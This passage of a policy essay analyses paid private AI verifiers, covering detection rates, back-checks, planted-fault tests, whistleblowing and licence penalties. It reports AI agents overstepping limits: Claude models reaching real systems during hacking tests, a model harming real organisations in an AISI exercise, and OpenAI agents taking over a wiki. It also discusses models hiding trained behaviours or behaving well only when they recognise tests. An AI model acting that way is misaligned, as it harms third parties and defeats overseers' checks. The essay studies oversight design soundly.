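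The best detection rate also depends on how severely the verifier punishes a developer it catches. In the example, a caught developer continues at half the safe speed. If it could continue at the full safe speed, good verifiers would need to detect about 73% of unsafe conduct to match society's threshold. If it were barred from the race, 45% would be enough. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, and Bova and colleagues find that such penalties improve welfare over a wider range of detection rates.

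They still prefer the half-speed penalty, because governments have rarely managed to exclude powerful companies from a market. Their example is Microsoft, which is still in the same markets after facing legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. If detection turned out to be too high, they would rather soften the penalties than tell verifiers to skip checks.

### Costlier checks and better cheap ones

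When the profit gap is zero, good checking becomes the norm with little help, both inside and outside the dilemma zone. As the gap grows, the same payment achieves less, and it fails once the gap exceeds the payment. With a payment of 1.2, good checking still takes over in about a third of attempts when the gap is 1.1, but almost never when the gap is 1.3. Evaluation costs could easily rise by 30% between one generation of AI models and the next, so a government would have to keep adjusting the payment.

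The scheme also weakens if low-quality verifiers become better at detecting unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2, high-quality checking stops being more profitable once low-quality verifiers detect more than 41% of unsafe conduct. If each developer were counted separately, the limit would be 17%.

This matters less at the example's 60% disaster risk, where even a poor verifier that detects 41% of unsafe conduct deters developers. It does harm when poor verifiers detect too little to deter them. At a 40% disaster risk, for instance, a verifier must detect 57% of unsafe conduct to make developers act safely. If poor verifiers detect 45%, they earn more than good ones but don't deter anyone.

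### Adding a bounty

Bova and colleagues also tried paying part of the money as a bounty. The scheme still worked when that part was 10%, though slightly less well, but it failed at 20%.

The incentive seems to collapse because a 20% bounty share leaves only 0.96 of the 1.2 payment for the vigilant part, which is less than the profit gap. A 10% share leaves 1.08, which is still enough. Good verifiers can't make up the difference with bounties because their conditional clients are safe. If this explanation is right, the breaking point is a bounty share of one-sixth, and a larger budget would raise it. With a total of 1.5, a 20% share would leave 1.2 for the vigilant part, as in the original example. The collapse is therefore a reason not to divert money from a payment that barely exceeds the profit gap, but it doesn't show that every scheme with a 20% bounty would fail.

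### Luck and the number of developers

The incentive works less well when firms are less likely to copy a strategy that earns more. Bova and colleagues tested this by lowering the chance of copying a clearly better strategy from 90% to 75%. The effect could be large for verifiers, whose gain from good checking is only 0.2. If their learning rate were 0.02, good checking would take over in 2.2% of attempts, compared with 2% by chance.

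A recent experiment suggests that people in such races behave noisily. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played as companies racing in pairs, without verifiers. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps but raised its risk of losing everything if it won. An evolutionary model fitted the results best with a learning rate of 0.01 and with players trying a random strategy 5% of the time. At that learning rate, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 more only 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the developers in Bova and colleagues' model. This is weak evidence about companies, because the players were online volunteers and the fit relies on three groups' typical behaviour.

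Luck also matters more when there are few developers. With 10 developers instead of 50, Bova and colleagues find less good checking in the dilemma zone and more where the risk is low. Suppose all developers are safe under good verifiers and one tries being unsafe. It earns less, so its strategy should die out. With 50 developers, the strategy spreads to all of them about once in 400,000 attempts. With 10, this happens about 4% of the time, and with three, 32%, barely below the 33% expected from luck alone. Verifiers paid 1.2 then stop checking well because they keep losing their payment.

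Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so the version with 50 developers probably overstates what the incentive would achieve among them. But so few companies probably wouldn't learn by copying one another at random, since they employ strategists and lawyers who can read the payment rule. Planning ahead would make good checking more common than in the simulations, but it could also make complacency worse. A patient developer could behave well for years, wait for its verifier to cut costs, and then take a large risk.

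Reducing the number of verifiers from 50 to 10 made no difference, but verifiers in the model do not compete for clients. Bova and colleagues expect that if they did, having fewer of them would make checking worse.

### Comparison with direct regulation

Bova and colleagues also replaced the verifiers with a government agency that checks developers itself and always does so well. With the same detection rate of 0.6, the agency removed all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, while the verifiers left some because they sometimes became complacent. But the agency also caught and slowed developers outside the zone, where society preferred them to take risks. Verifiers mostly gave up there, since they couldn't deter developers or catch enough of them to keep the payment. Bova and colleagues conclude that a regulatory market handles uncertainty about the risk much better, because it can fail where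 regulation isn't needed.

The loss from overregulation comes largely from how the model treats developers that get caught. With a disaster risk of 10% and a speed advantage of 1.5, two unsafe developers earn an average of 67.5 each if nobody checks them and 43.2 each under the agency, a loss of 36%. When the agency catches only one, the other wins at full speed and their combined payoff doesn't change, so all of the loss comes from races where the agency catches and bars both. If both instead received the small share of the prize listed in the payoff table, the loss would be 27%. If the agency let both continue at the safe speed, it would be about 9%.

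Verifiers also give up when they should only because the example's detection rate happens to be 60%. At that rate, good checking fails to deter developers in almost exactly the cases where society doesn't want them deterred. If good verifiers detected only 40% of unsafe conduct, they would also give up when the disaster risk was between 33% and 59%, even though society wants safety in that range. If they detected 80%, they would make developers act safely even when the risk was negligible, just as the agency would.

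Assuming that a public agency and private verifiers have equal detection rates could favour either one. Clark and Hadfield proposed regulatory markets partly because they doubted that public agencies could hire enough experts. An agency that detected 40% of unsafe conduct would leave much of the dilemma zone unsafe, but it would also overregulate less. But developers don't choose or pay a public agency, so it might check more strictly than private verifiers would.

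The agency in the model also cannot adjust its rules. A real agency could learn that a type of system causes little harm and inspect it less. The vigilant incentive already requires the government to gather much of the information needed to do this, because it has to find every unsafe developer that a verifier missed. The government may get this information too late to stop a release, but it could still use it to relax its rules for the next one.

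A real agency also would not always check well. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), government regulators can choose to do nothing, and tend to as the cost of regulating rises. They act more often when they benefit more from regulating or lose more reputation by failing to. Such inaction makes direct regulation look less reliable than in Bova and colleagues' comparison, but it is also a problem for the vigilant incentive, which depends on the government to keep looking for missed failures. Bova and colleagues regard government monitoring and private verifiers as complements.

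### Harm to outsiders

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that its measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs.

Bova and colleagues also consider two versions of the model in which a disaster harms more than the developer that causes it. In the first, a disaster hurts all developers, for example by provoking a government backlash against the whole industry. The dilemma zone grows because disasters are more likely, but good checking also deters developers more easily. In the second, outsiders suffer harm that developers ignore. When this externality is 20% of the benefit to society of having the new AI capability as soon as possible, verifiers improve welfare significantly more than in the base case. With large enough externalities, overregulation is no longer a serious concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. However, Bova and colleagues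 compare verifiers with direct regulation only on the base measure.

A simple extension shows how quickly the conclusion can change. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders *h* times the value of the prize. Society then prefers safety whenever the disaster risk exceeds:

(1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + *h*)

With a speed advantage of 1.5, this is 33% if outsiders suffer no harm, 17% if the harm equals the prize and 3% if it is ten times the prize. Terrorists who used Norwood's model to start a pandemic could do far more harm than ten times the prize. Strict checking would then be worthwhile at almost any plausible risk, and most of what the base case counts as overregulation would be sensible caution.

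Counting harm to outsiders changes the result of Bova and colleagues' illustration too. They imagine that language models such as GPT-4 carry a disaster risk of around 50%, through misinformation, and that skipping safety makes development four times as fast. On the base measure, society prefers safety only when the risk is above 75%, so checking would mainly cause overregulation. But if a disaster harmed outsiders by more than half the value of the prize, the threshold would fall below 50%, and society would want these developers to be safe.

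Where overregulation is a real danger, Bova and colleagues suggest combining low payments with voluntary safety agreements, in which developers accept shared rules and a penalty for breaking them. Verifiers could enforce these agreements. Developers would have no reason to agree on rules that mainly protect outsiders, so the government would still have to set those.

### Visible quality

The low cost of the vigilant incentive depends most on developers being able to see how good their verifier is. If they couldn't, good checking would no longer make a verifier's own clients safer, and the vigilant incentive would be no stronger than a bounty of the same size. A payment of 1.2 would achieve nothing, and even a payment of 10 would leave about 17% of developers unsafe.

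The payment also has to be larger when only some developers can judge their verifier. If half of all developers can't and act safely as a precaution, a poor verifier keeps its payment for them, so the payment has to exceed 2 to make good checking more profitable.

Several later models examine where such knowledge comes from. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust an AI system partly on the regulators' reputation, which the model assumes is public from the start. *Media and responsible AI governance* makes the information costly. Its commentators can pay to find out what a regulator or developer is doing, or they can guess. If all users follow their advice, investigating is worthwhile only when:

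*p*<sub>w</sub>(*b*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>w</sub>) > *c*<sub>I</sub>

Here *p*<sub>w</sub> is the chance that a guess is wrong, *b*<sub>I</sub> is the reputation gained from correct advice, *c*<sub>w</sub> is the reputation lost from wrong advice, and *c*<sub>I</sub> is the cost of investigating. When commentators have little reputation at stake, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

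It also matters whom the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, developers become safe and regulators stop investing in their own checks. If they report on regulators, regulators have more reason to do their job. This suggests that in a regulatory market, publishing evidence about verifiers' quality would support good checking more directly than publishing safety reports about developers. However, the model doesn't include verifiers that compete for clients, so it can't confirm this.

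### Collusion and price

Bova and colleagues argue that a regulatory market would resist collusion better than a single regulator, because even a powerful company would struggle to corrupt most of the verifiers it might work with. But a developer that chooses its own verifier only needs to find one that is lenient. Bova and colleagues recommend that researchers develop formal tests for collusion, modelled on the evidence used in antitrust cases.

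Verifiers in the model also don't compete on price, whereas developers in the market Ball describes compare private regulators by cost and efficiency. Price competition could help at first, because with conditional clients and a payment of 1.2, a good verifier can charge up to 0.2 less than a poor one and still earn as much.

When clients are always safe, this advantage reverses. Both verifiers keep the payment, and the poor one can charge up to 1 less because it does not check. The safest developers would then have a financial reason to hire the worst verifiers, and complacency could set in even faster than in the simulations.

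### Whether developers race this way

The model assumes that the first developer to finish wins a large prize, and that developers weigh this prize against the risk of disaster. With a speed advantage of 1.5, as in Bova and colleagues' example, developers in the model would be unsafe at a 60% risk and safe at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment used the same speed advantage, but players were about equally likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. The experiment calculated risk differently, in proportion to how often a player was unsafe, so this is only a rough test of the model.

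Players were more likely to act unsafely after their rival had done so, and when they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses. If companies react similarly, punishing a developer by slowing it down could backfire, because falling behind would give it a reason to take more risks later. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the same race to more than two companies, with AI models as the players, and reports that the models follow more extreme strategies than people do.

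Competition may also have a different effect where there is no single prize. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost the businesses money, so a safer chatbot helps them compete. Competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment.

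Tsoy's result applies to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't contradict the race model where the danger is greatest. But it suggests that governments may not need to pay verifiers as much to check ordinary products. The supplier, the company most like Norwood, still needs outside pressure.

Finally, the model assumes that good verifiers affect all developers equally, which is false if some countries have no regulatory market. Suppose Norwood has a good verifier and races an unsafe foreign rival that nobody checks. If Norwood is safe, it always loses and earns −1. If it is unsafe, it has a 40% chance of escaping detection and competing on equal terms, which is worth 12 on average. So Tarn's checks would not make Norwood safe, even with a perfectly designed payment.

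## Finding out what the verifier missed

The government can take back Tarn's payment only if it learns that Tarn missed a failure. Bova and colleagues assume it always finds out, which is one reason the vigilant incentive looks so cheap.

### The discovery rate in the model

The extension below is not in the paper. Let *d* be the discovery rate, as in the earlier illustration of what a failing report costs Tarn. A low-quality verifier with conditional clients now loses its payment only if it misses a failure and the government finds out, so it earns *r*<sub>l</sub> + *g*[1 − *d*(1 − *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>)] on average. A high-quality verifier's clients are safe, so it still earns *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g*. Good checking is more profitable when:

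*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>) / [*d*(1 − *p*<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>)]

If low-quality verifiers detect nothing, the payment must exceed the profit gap divided by the discovery rate. With a profit gap of 1, this gives:

| Discovery rate | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |

The payment of 1.2 in the original example works only if the government discovers more than 83% of missed failures. If a thorough check costs Tarn an extra $1 million and the discovery rate is 5%, the payment has to exceed $20 million per developer.

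A larger payment can fully make up for a lower discovery rate, because only the product of the two affects which kind of verifier earns more. A payment of 12 with a discovery rate of 10% leads to the same cycle of vigilance and complacency as a payment of 1.2 with certain discovery. But the government then recovers only a tenth of the payments it should, so its average spending rises from about 0.8 to about 11.6 per developer.

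Delay weakens the incentive further. If the government takes five years to discover a failure, and Tarn values money 10% less for each year it has to wait, a $10 million loss counts as only $5.9 million today. Tarn may also have spent the money or closed by then. The government could hold the payment in an account for those five years, but verifiers would then have to finance years of work themselves, which new firms could rarely afford.

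### Waiting for incidents

The government will learn of some missed failures because they cause harm. This is a poor way to find out about the gravest dangers. Suppose one hidden fault in fifty causes visible harm within ten years, and investigators trace half of these cases back to the fault. The discovery rate is then 1%, and the payment has to exceed 100. Taking back the payment would also not help the victims.

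Even developers can take months to notice incidents involving their own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review helped, but Anthropic also had complete access to its own records, which a government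 would not have.

Gaps in safeguards can last even longer. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A developer may also know about an incident and keep quiet. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. A duty to report incidents would help, but a developer that expects a report to cost its verifier money might still hesitate, especially if it likes that verifier.

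### Back-checks

A back-check is a second, independent check of a sample of cases that a verifier has already assessed. Researchers used back-checks on factory auditors in Gujarat. With back-checks, the government doesn't have to wait for harm to learn what a verifier missed, and it can choose the discovery rate to some extent. That rate is the share of cases re-examined multiplied by the second checker's chance of finding what the first one missed. If the government re-examines one case in five and the second checker finds 60% of missed failures, the discovery rate is 12% and the payment must exceed 8.3.

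More back-checks allow a smaller payment. Suppose a back-check costs $5 million and the profit gap is $1 million. Re-examining every tenth case costs an average of $0.5 million per developer, but the payment must be $16.7 million. Re-examining every case costs $5 million and reduces the payment to $1.7 million. The combined cost is lowest, at about $5.8 million, when the government re-examines 58% of cases. The government could re-examine fewer cases if it recovered most of the verifiers' extra profit through licence fees, as Becker and Stigler suggested for enforcers.

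These sums assume that the two checkers' mistakes are independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, analyse what happens when they aren't. They are mainly interested in AI systems that audit other AI systems built on the same underlying model, but their formula applies to any two checkers. If each misses a share *m* of failures, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a failure is:

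*m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 40%, both checkers miss 16% of failures if their mistakes are independent and 28% if the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the back-check finds only 30% of what the first checker missed, half as much as when mistakes are independent. Hiring more checkers helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them provides no more information than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

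They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, in which a second agent from the same model family helps the company's staff, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is illustrative rather than measured, and it assumes, among other things, that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first.

Using different models or people removes only some of the correlation, because some problems are hard for everyone. In an older experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance.

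Blind spots shared by the verifier and the second checker are a bigger problem for public safety than for the verifier's incentive. A verifier that skips its tests misses easy faults as well as hard ones, so a competent second checker should find many of them. Back-checks can therefore still expose a lazy verifier, but they are much less useful against dangers neither firm knows how to look for.

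A back-check also has to examine the system as it was when the verifier tested it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The government would need a preserved copy of the version that Tarn tested, including its safeguards and settings. Without one, Tarn could blame any later failure on an update.

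Someone also has to check the back-checkers. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici 2021) gives a reason not to expect too much from extra layers of checking. In its model, each guardian watches the next, none has ethical motives, and neighbours can bargain to avoid a punishment. Monitoring then fails unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Real inspectors often have ethical motives, so the result is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows why the second checker should do no business with the first one or its client.

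### What METR could see

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much a second check depends on access. METR was checking Anthropic's assessment of itself, not the work of a licensed verifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

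For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, and they called their October review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. They also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing material it had withheld from the public. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

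METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that AI systems will automate AI research. METR had much deeper access this time, including extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

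The reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access contributed. Because the October review checked a document, Jurkovic and colleagues could conclude that the evidence was inadequate but could not find a failure that Anthropic had not recorded. A verdict of "inadequate evidence" would be hard to handle under the vigilant incentive, because it casts doubt on the first check without showing that the first checker missed anything.

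### Government tests

A government can also test models itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

The number of times a verifier runs a test strongly affects its chance of finding a problem. If a model misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, a single run has a 79% chance of missing the problem, but ten runs have only about a 10% chance. If it misbehaves once in a thousand runs, even 43 runs will probably show nothing. A verifier that ran a test once might honestly report a clean result that a government later contradicts by repeating the test.

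AISI's exercise also caused harm. AISI gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access in such tests.

Government testing also needs experts whom public agencies struggle to recruit. Testing a sample of models takes fewer experts than testing every model, but they need to be at least as skilled as the verifiers' experts. Otherwise, they will find only what a competent verifier would have found.

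### Whistleblowers

Employees of the verifier or the developer sometimes know that a check was careless. One of Tarn's biologists, for example, may have watched a colleague sign off on tests that nobody ran. A tip from her costs the government almost nothing and can reveal things that no outside test would.

She will stay silent if she expects Tarn to find out and punish her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) model this problem in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. If the government investigates only when someone complains, the firm can infer from any investigation that someone has talked, and in a small team it can guess who. The firm can then silence its staff by threatening to retaliate after any investigation, so a government that responds too reliably to complaints may stop receiving them.

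Chassang and Padró i Miquel's remedy is to make an investigation weaker evidence that somebody complained. For example, if one case in ten leads to a complaint, the government might investigate 40% of complaints and a random 10% of the other cases. When Tarn comes under investigation, the chance that somebody complained is then only 31%. But the government also ignores 60% of complaints, many of them true. That would be hard to defend for a danger as grave as a biological weapon, and investigating many more cases at random might be a better way to protect the biologist.

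### Faults planted to test the verifier

Incidents, back-checks and tips reveal nothing about a verifier whose clients are all safe. In Bova and colleagues' model this is how verifiers become complacent. The government could test such a verifier by planting faults and seeing whether the verifier finds them.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) shows why something like this is necessary when nobody else can see what the monitor sees. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same name begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give whichever report earns the bonus without counting. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him a reason to count.

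Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count, because he can't otherwise know which answer will earn his wage.

Rahman works out the payments in a second example, with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Checking on Friday costs Robinson $1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability *μ* and to be idle the rest of the time. Robinson gets 1/*μ* dollars if he correctly reports that Friday worked, and 1/(1 − *μ*) dollars if he correctly reports that Friday was idle. If he checks, he earns an average of $2, or $1 after the cost of checking. If he guesses, he earns an average of $1 whichever answer he gives. He therefore does equally well by checking or guessing, and slightly higher pay would make him prefer to check.

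| Share of the time Friday works | Pay for correctly reporting work | Pay for correctly reporting idleness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $2 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $10 |
| 99% | $1.01 | $100 |

If Friday always worked, Robinson could report this without looking and always be right. Friday would then have no reason to work. The owner can get as close as she likes to perfect conduct, but only by offering larger rewards for spotting lapses as they become rarer. Any limit on what she can pay therefore limits how close she can get.

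The arranged lapse doesn't have to be harmful. Rahman notes that the owner could ask Friday to change the colour of his socks instead, as long as Robinson can discover this only by monitoring. A government could likewise plant a harmless oddity in a model, provided finding it takes the same work as finding a real danger.

Covert tests of this kind are common. Rahman mentions fake bomb images on airport baggage inspectors' screens, wallets of marked money that police investigators dropped near patrol officers, and images of known quality mixed into the work of people paid to judge images online.

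Planted faults could prevent complacency under the vigilant incentive, but a payment of 1.2 would be too small. Suppose that all of Tarn's clients are safe, that the government plants a fault in a share *k* of cases, and that a good verifier finds a planted fault with probability *p*<sub>h</sub>. The government knows about every fault it planted, so it discovers every miss. Good checking pays better when the payment *g* exceeds the profit gap divided by *kp*<sub>h</sub>. With a gap of 1, faults in a tenth of cases and a 60% chance of finding them, the payment must exceed 16.7. If the faults were easier and good verifiers found 95% of them, the threshold would fall to about 10.5, but a mediocre verifier might find those faults too.

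A few planted faults are enough to tell a good verifier from one that does nothing. A verifier that finds 60% of planted faults has only a 1% chance of missing five in a row. The government would also have to count false alarms, since a verifier could otherwise pass by reporting a fault in every model. Rahman's contract does this by paying for accuracy on both faulty and sound models.

The main practical difficulty is secrecy. Rahman's scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Norwood would have a similar reason to warn Tarn, because both benefit if Tarn looks diligent without troubling Norwood further. The government could submit a model under the name of an invented company, but a verifier with three well-known clients would notice a new one. It could instead have a few Norwood employees swap in an altered copy for Tarn to test, but those employees would have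 to keep the swap secret. Someone would also have to ensure that Norwood never released the altered copy by mistake.

### How often AI auditors find planted faults

Researchers have begun to measure detection using models with deliberately planted flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a particular country, and was trained not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

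The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any were right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and set of tools.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
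|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a steering tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best tool, which prompts the model to continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

The best result is close to the 60% detection rate that Bova and colleagues assumed for good verifiers, but this is a coincidence. With chat alone, the auditor fell slightly short of the 38% that good verifiers need to deter developers in Bova and colleagues' example.

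Sheshadri and colleagues found that giving the auditor more tools did not reliably improve its audits. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the auditor, because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the important evidence or drew the wrong conclusions from it. Requiring verifiers to own certain tools as a condition of their licence would therefore do little to guarantee good audits.

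These rates are hard to transfer to real verification. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a verifier that named ten suspicions per model would raise at least nine false alarms. The auditor also knew that every model in the benchmark had a flaw. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a team of experts with more time and better AI tools might do much better. We can more safely conclude that detection rates vary greatly with the fault, the tools and the way the model was trained. The best tool raised success to 86.6% on the easiest group of models, but lost most of its advantage on the hardest group.

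### Negligence or an unfindable failure

A verifier is supposed to lose its payment only for failures it should have caught, but in Bova and colleagues' model it loses the payment for every failure it misses. In practice, Tarn might have missed a fault because it assigned too few staff, or because nobody had yet imagined that kind of fault.

Punishing verifiers for faults they couldn't have found makes verification less profitable without making them check better, because good and bad verifiers miss those faults equally often. With the original payment of 1.2, and if missed faults are always discovered, a good verifier earns 0.2 per developer. If 5% of models have a fault that no verifier could find, this falls to 0.14. If 20% do, the verifier loses money and leaves the market. Bova and colleagues similarly warn that if negligent verifiers are fined, good ones must be unlikely to face a large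 fine, either because they detect most failures or because they can show that they did everything they could and were honest about their uncertainty.

One way to judge a miss is to give the preserved model to several other verifiers without telling them that it failed, mixed in with sound models so that they can't guess. If each competent verifier would find the fault 60% of the time, independently, the chance that three of them all miss it is about 6%. So if all three miss it, Tarn was probably not negligent by the standards of its industry. But the whole industry may be careless in the same way, or rely on the same AI model to do its testing. If a government always excused a miss because other verifiers missed the fault too, verifiers would have no reason to look for faults that their rivals don't look for.

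The verifier's records provide a second kind of evidence. Tarn could deposit its test plan and raw results with a third party before anyone knows how the model performs in use, so that it can't change them afterwards. Genuine records can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an online monitoring exercise in which the content of 298 web pages had changed, but 294 of them were still the same length. A check that compared only length would have missed nearly every change, even though its records were authentic. They propose recording whether each observation was complete, which cases it came from and what it left out. If Tarn's records show that it tested only questions in English, for instance, the government can ask whether a careful verifier would have stopped there.

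Judging negligence requires some agreement on what careful work looks like, which exists for some dangers but hardly at all for others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A model may score well on existing tests only because training taught it to do well on them. For these risks, a government could reasonably take back a payment if the verifier skipped agreed tests or overstated its confidence, but not simply for being wrong.

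### From small faults to severe ones

If verification works, serious incidents should become rare, and the government will have little evidence about which verifiers could detect one. Bova and colleagues therefore expect regulators to judge verifiers by the smaller lapses those verifiers find. They think this is fair in many cases, provided the methods that catch small lapses overlap enough with those needed to catch severe ones.

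AuditBench gives some reason for doubt, even though it doesn't rank its behaviours by severity. Using chat alone, the auditor identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the summaries from the testing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor tested on only one of these behaviours would have earned a misleading reputation. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they appear in ordinary conversation. Other behaviours appear only in particular situations, which the auditor has to think of first.

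Severe faults may well be of the second kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass every test that would reveal milder faults.

Planted faults can reduce this problem if the government varies how severe and how well hidden they are. If a verifier finds all of 20 planted faults, the government can be 95% confident that its detection rate for such faults is at least 86%. That confidence doesn't extend to other kinds of faults, and verifiers that know what the government usually plants will train their staff to find those faults. The government would have to keep inventing new ones, with help from people who study the most dangerous failures, and it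 still couldn't plant faults that nobody has thought of.

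## Licences, liability and reputation as penalties for a missed failure

If the government discovers only one missed failure in ten, the payment under the vigilant incentive has to be ten times the profit gap, and most of it is profit for good verifiers. The government could pay much less if a verifier stood to lose something else as well. Call this extra loss *F*. If low-quality verifiers detect nothing and their conditional clients cut corners, good checking is more profitable when:

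*d*(*g* + *F*) > *r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>

With a payment of 1.2, a discovery rate of 10% and a profit gap of 1, *F* must exceed 8.8. If a thorough check costs Tarn an extra $1 million, the government can pay it $1.2 million, as long as Tarn expects to lose more than another $8.8 million whenever a missed failure comes to light. That loss could be a fine, court-ordered damages to victims, or future business that Tarn loses along with its licence or reputation.

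### Losing the licence

Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence, which takes away all the profit the verifier expected from future clients. Under a vigilant incentive, that profit may be small. A payment of $1.2 million leaves a good verifier $0.2 million per client each year, and at an interest rate of 10% the right to earn that indefinitely is worth $2 million. Tarn would need at least five clients for its licence to be worth more than $8.8 million. Keeping the payment as low as possible therefore also makes losing the licence a weaker penalty.

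The threat of revocation is also hard to believe when too few other verifiers could take over the clients, as with the large rating agencies. Tarn knows this, and every client it wins makes revocation less likely.

Milder sanctions are easier to carry out. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform, lets the SEC suspend or revoke a rating agency's registration for a single class of securities (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, 2015). An AI regulator could similarly bar Tarn from testing for biological dangers but let it keep testing for hacking skills, or let it keep its current clients but take no new ones.

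Licensing in several countries might also help. Hadfield and Clark expect verifiers to work globally, licensed by each government, and suggest that governments could recognize one another's tests. Foreign verifiers could then take over some of Tarn's clients. Tarn would also have more to lose if other governments followed the first one's decision, though they might equally well ignore it.

### Evidence from financial auditors

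Listed companies in the United States choose and pay their own auditors, much as developers would choose verifiers. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected these auditors, every year for firms with 100 or more listed clients and at least every three years for the rest. In each inspection, it re-examines a sample of the firm's audits and publishes a report. It can also fine auditors or revoke their registration.

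Some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls and more often issued "going concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. Their clients also did less to manage their reported earnings.

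*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* finds that audits with going-concern opinions were more likely to have deficiencies, perhaps because some auditors used the warning as a disclaimer. More warnings therefore do not always mean better audits, which makes Lamoreaux's result on clients' earnings more convincing than the result on going-concern opinions. The countries that block inspections may also differ from other countries in ways that affect audits.

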